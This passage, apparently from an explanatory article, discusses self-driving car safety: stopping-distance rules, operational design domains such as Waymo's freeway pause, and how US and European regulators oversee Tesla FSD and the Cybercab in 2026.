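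RSS has similar rules for cars side by side and for giving way. Another rule requires care where the view is blocked, such as where a parked lorry could hide a pedestrian. If someone could step out 15 metres ahead, a car that takes half a second to respond, without accelerating in that time, and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is travelling at 10 metres per second or less. An end-to-end network may never learn to slow down there from a privileged expert, which had no need to, but a rule can impose the limit.

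The formula also shows when it is too late for any rule to prevent a collision. At 20 metres per second, the safe gap to a stationary vehicle is 54 metres. If the car first detects a stopped lorry at 30 metres, it will still hit the lorry at about 11 metres per second, even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it never detects the lorry, as happened with some vehicles in the FSD crashes, the formula cannot be applied. The distance rule also would not stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction. Preventing that requires a separate rule and a correct reading of the light.

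### Limiting where the car drives

A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. Engineers call the permitted roads, speeds and weather the *operational design domain*. Waymo's freeway pause is a limit of this type. It keeps the company's cars out of freeway work zones, but roadworks also appear on city streets, where Waymo continued to offer rides.

Limits that follow a map are easy to enforce because the car can track its location. Limits that depend on conditions such as fog or glare are harder because the car has to detect those conditions, which NHTSA suspects FSD of failing to do. A sudden closure or a police roadblock can also create an unfamiliar scene on a permitted road within minutes.

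When a Level 2 car leaves its permitted conditions, it can hand control to its driver, but a driverless car has to find somewhere to stop. Stopping can cause harm. The senators' letter cites an April 2026 news report that five Waymo cars had blocked emergency workers at a shooting.

### What the rules require in 2026

American federal rules rely more on reporting and recalls than on approval in advance. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, manufacturers must report certain crashes if a Level 2 or driverless system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. They don't have to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports. They also don't have to report near misses, or traffic violations that don't involve a crash. NHTSA has described the order as a way to spot defects early, not to compare companies.

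The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and the data behind any public claim about safety. They also object that Tesla regularly withholds details of FSD crashes as confidential business information, which no other company does. NHTSA can review these confidentiality requests, and the senators asked why it allows them.

States can act before a defect inquiry ends. California issues permits for driverless cars, and it changed Waymo's on the day it found the hazard, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Permits don't help with FSD in private cars, where the law treats the human as the driver.

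European regulators have to approve a system before customers can use it. The Dutch regulator, RDW, has approved FSD and is seeking clearance for the whole European Union. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures" before deciding.

Tesla is removing the human supervisor from some of its cars. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and Tesla did so for the Cybercab. On the same day NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that decision (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car without manual controls. Many of the standards concern equipment such as brakes and mirrors,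 and meeting those does not ensure that a car will stop at red lights.
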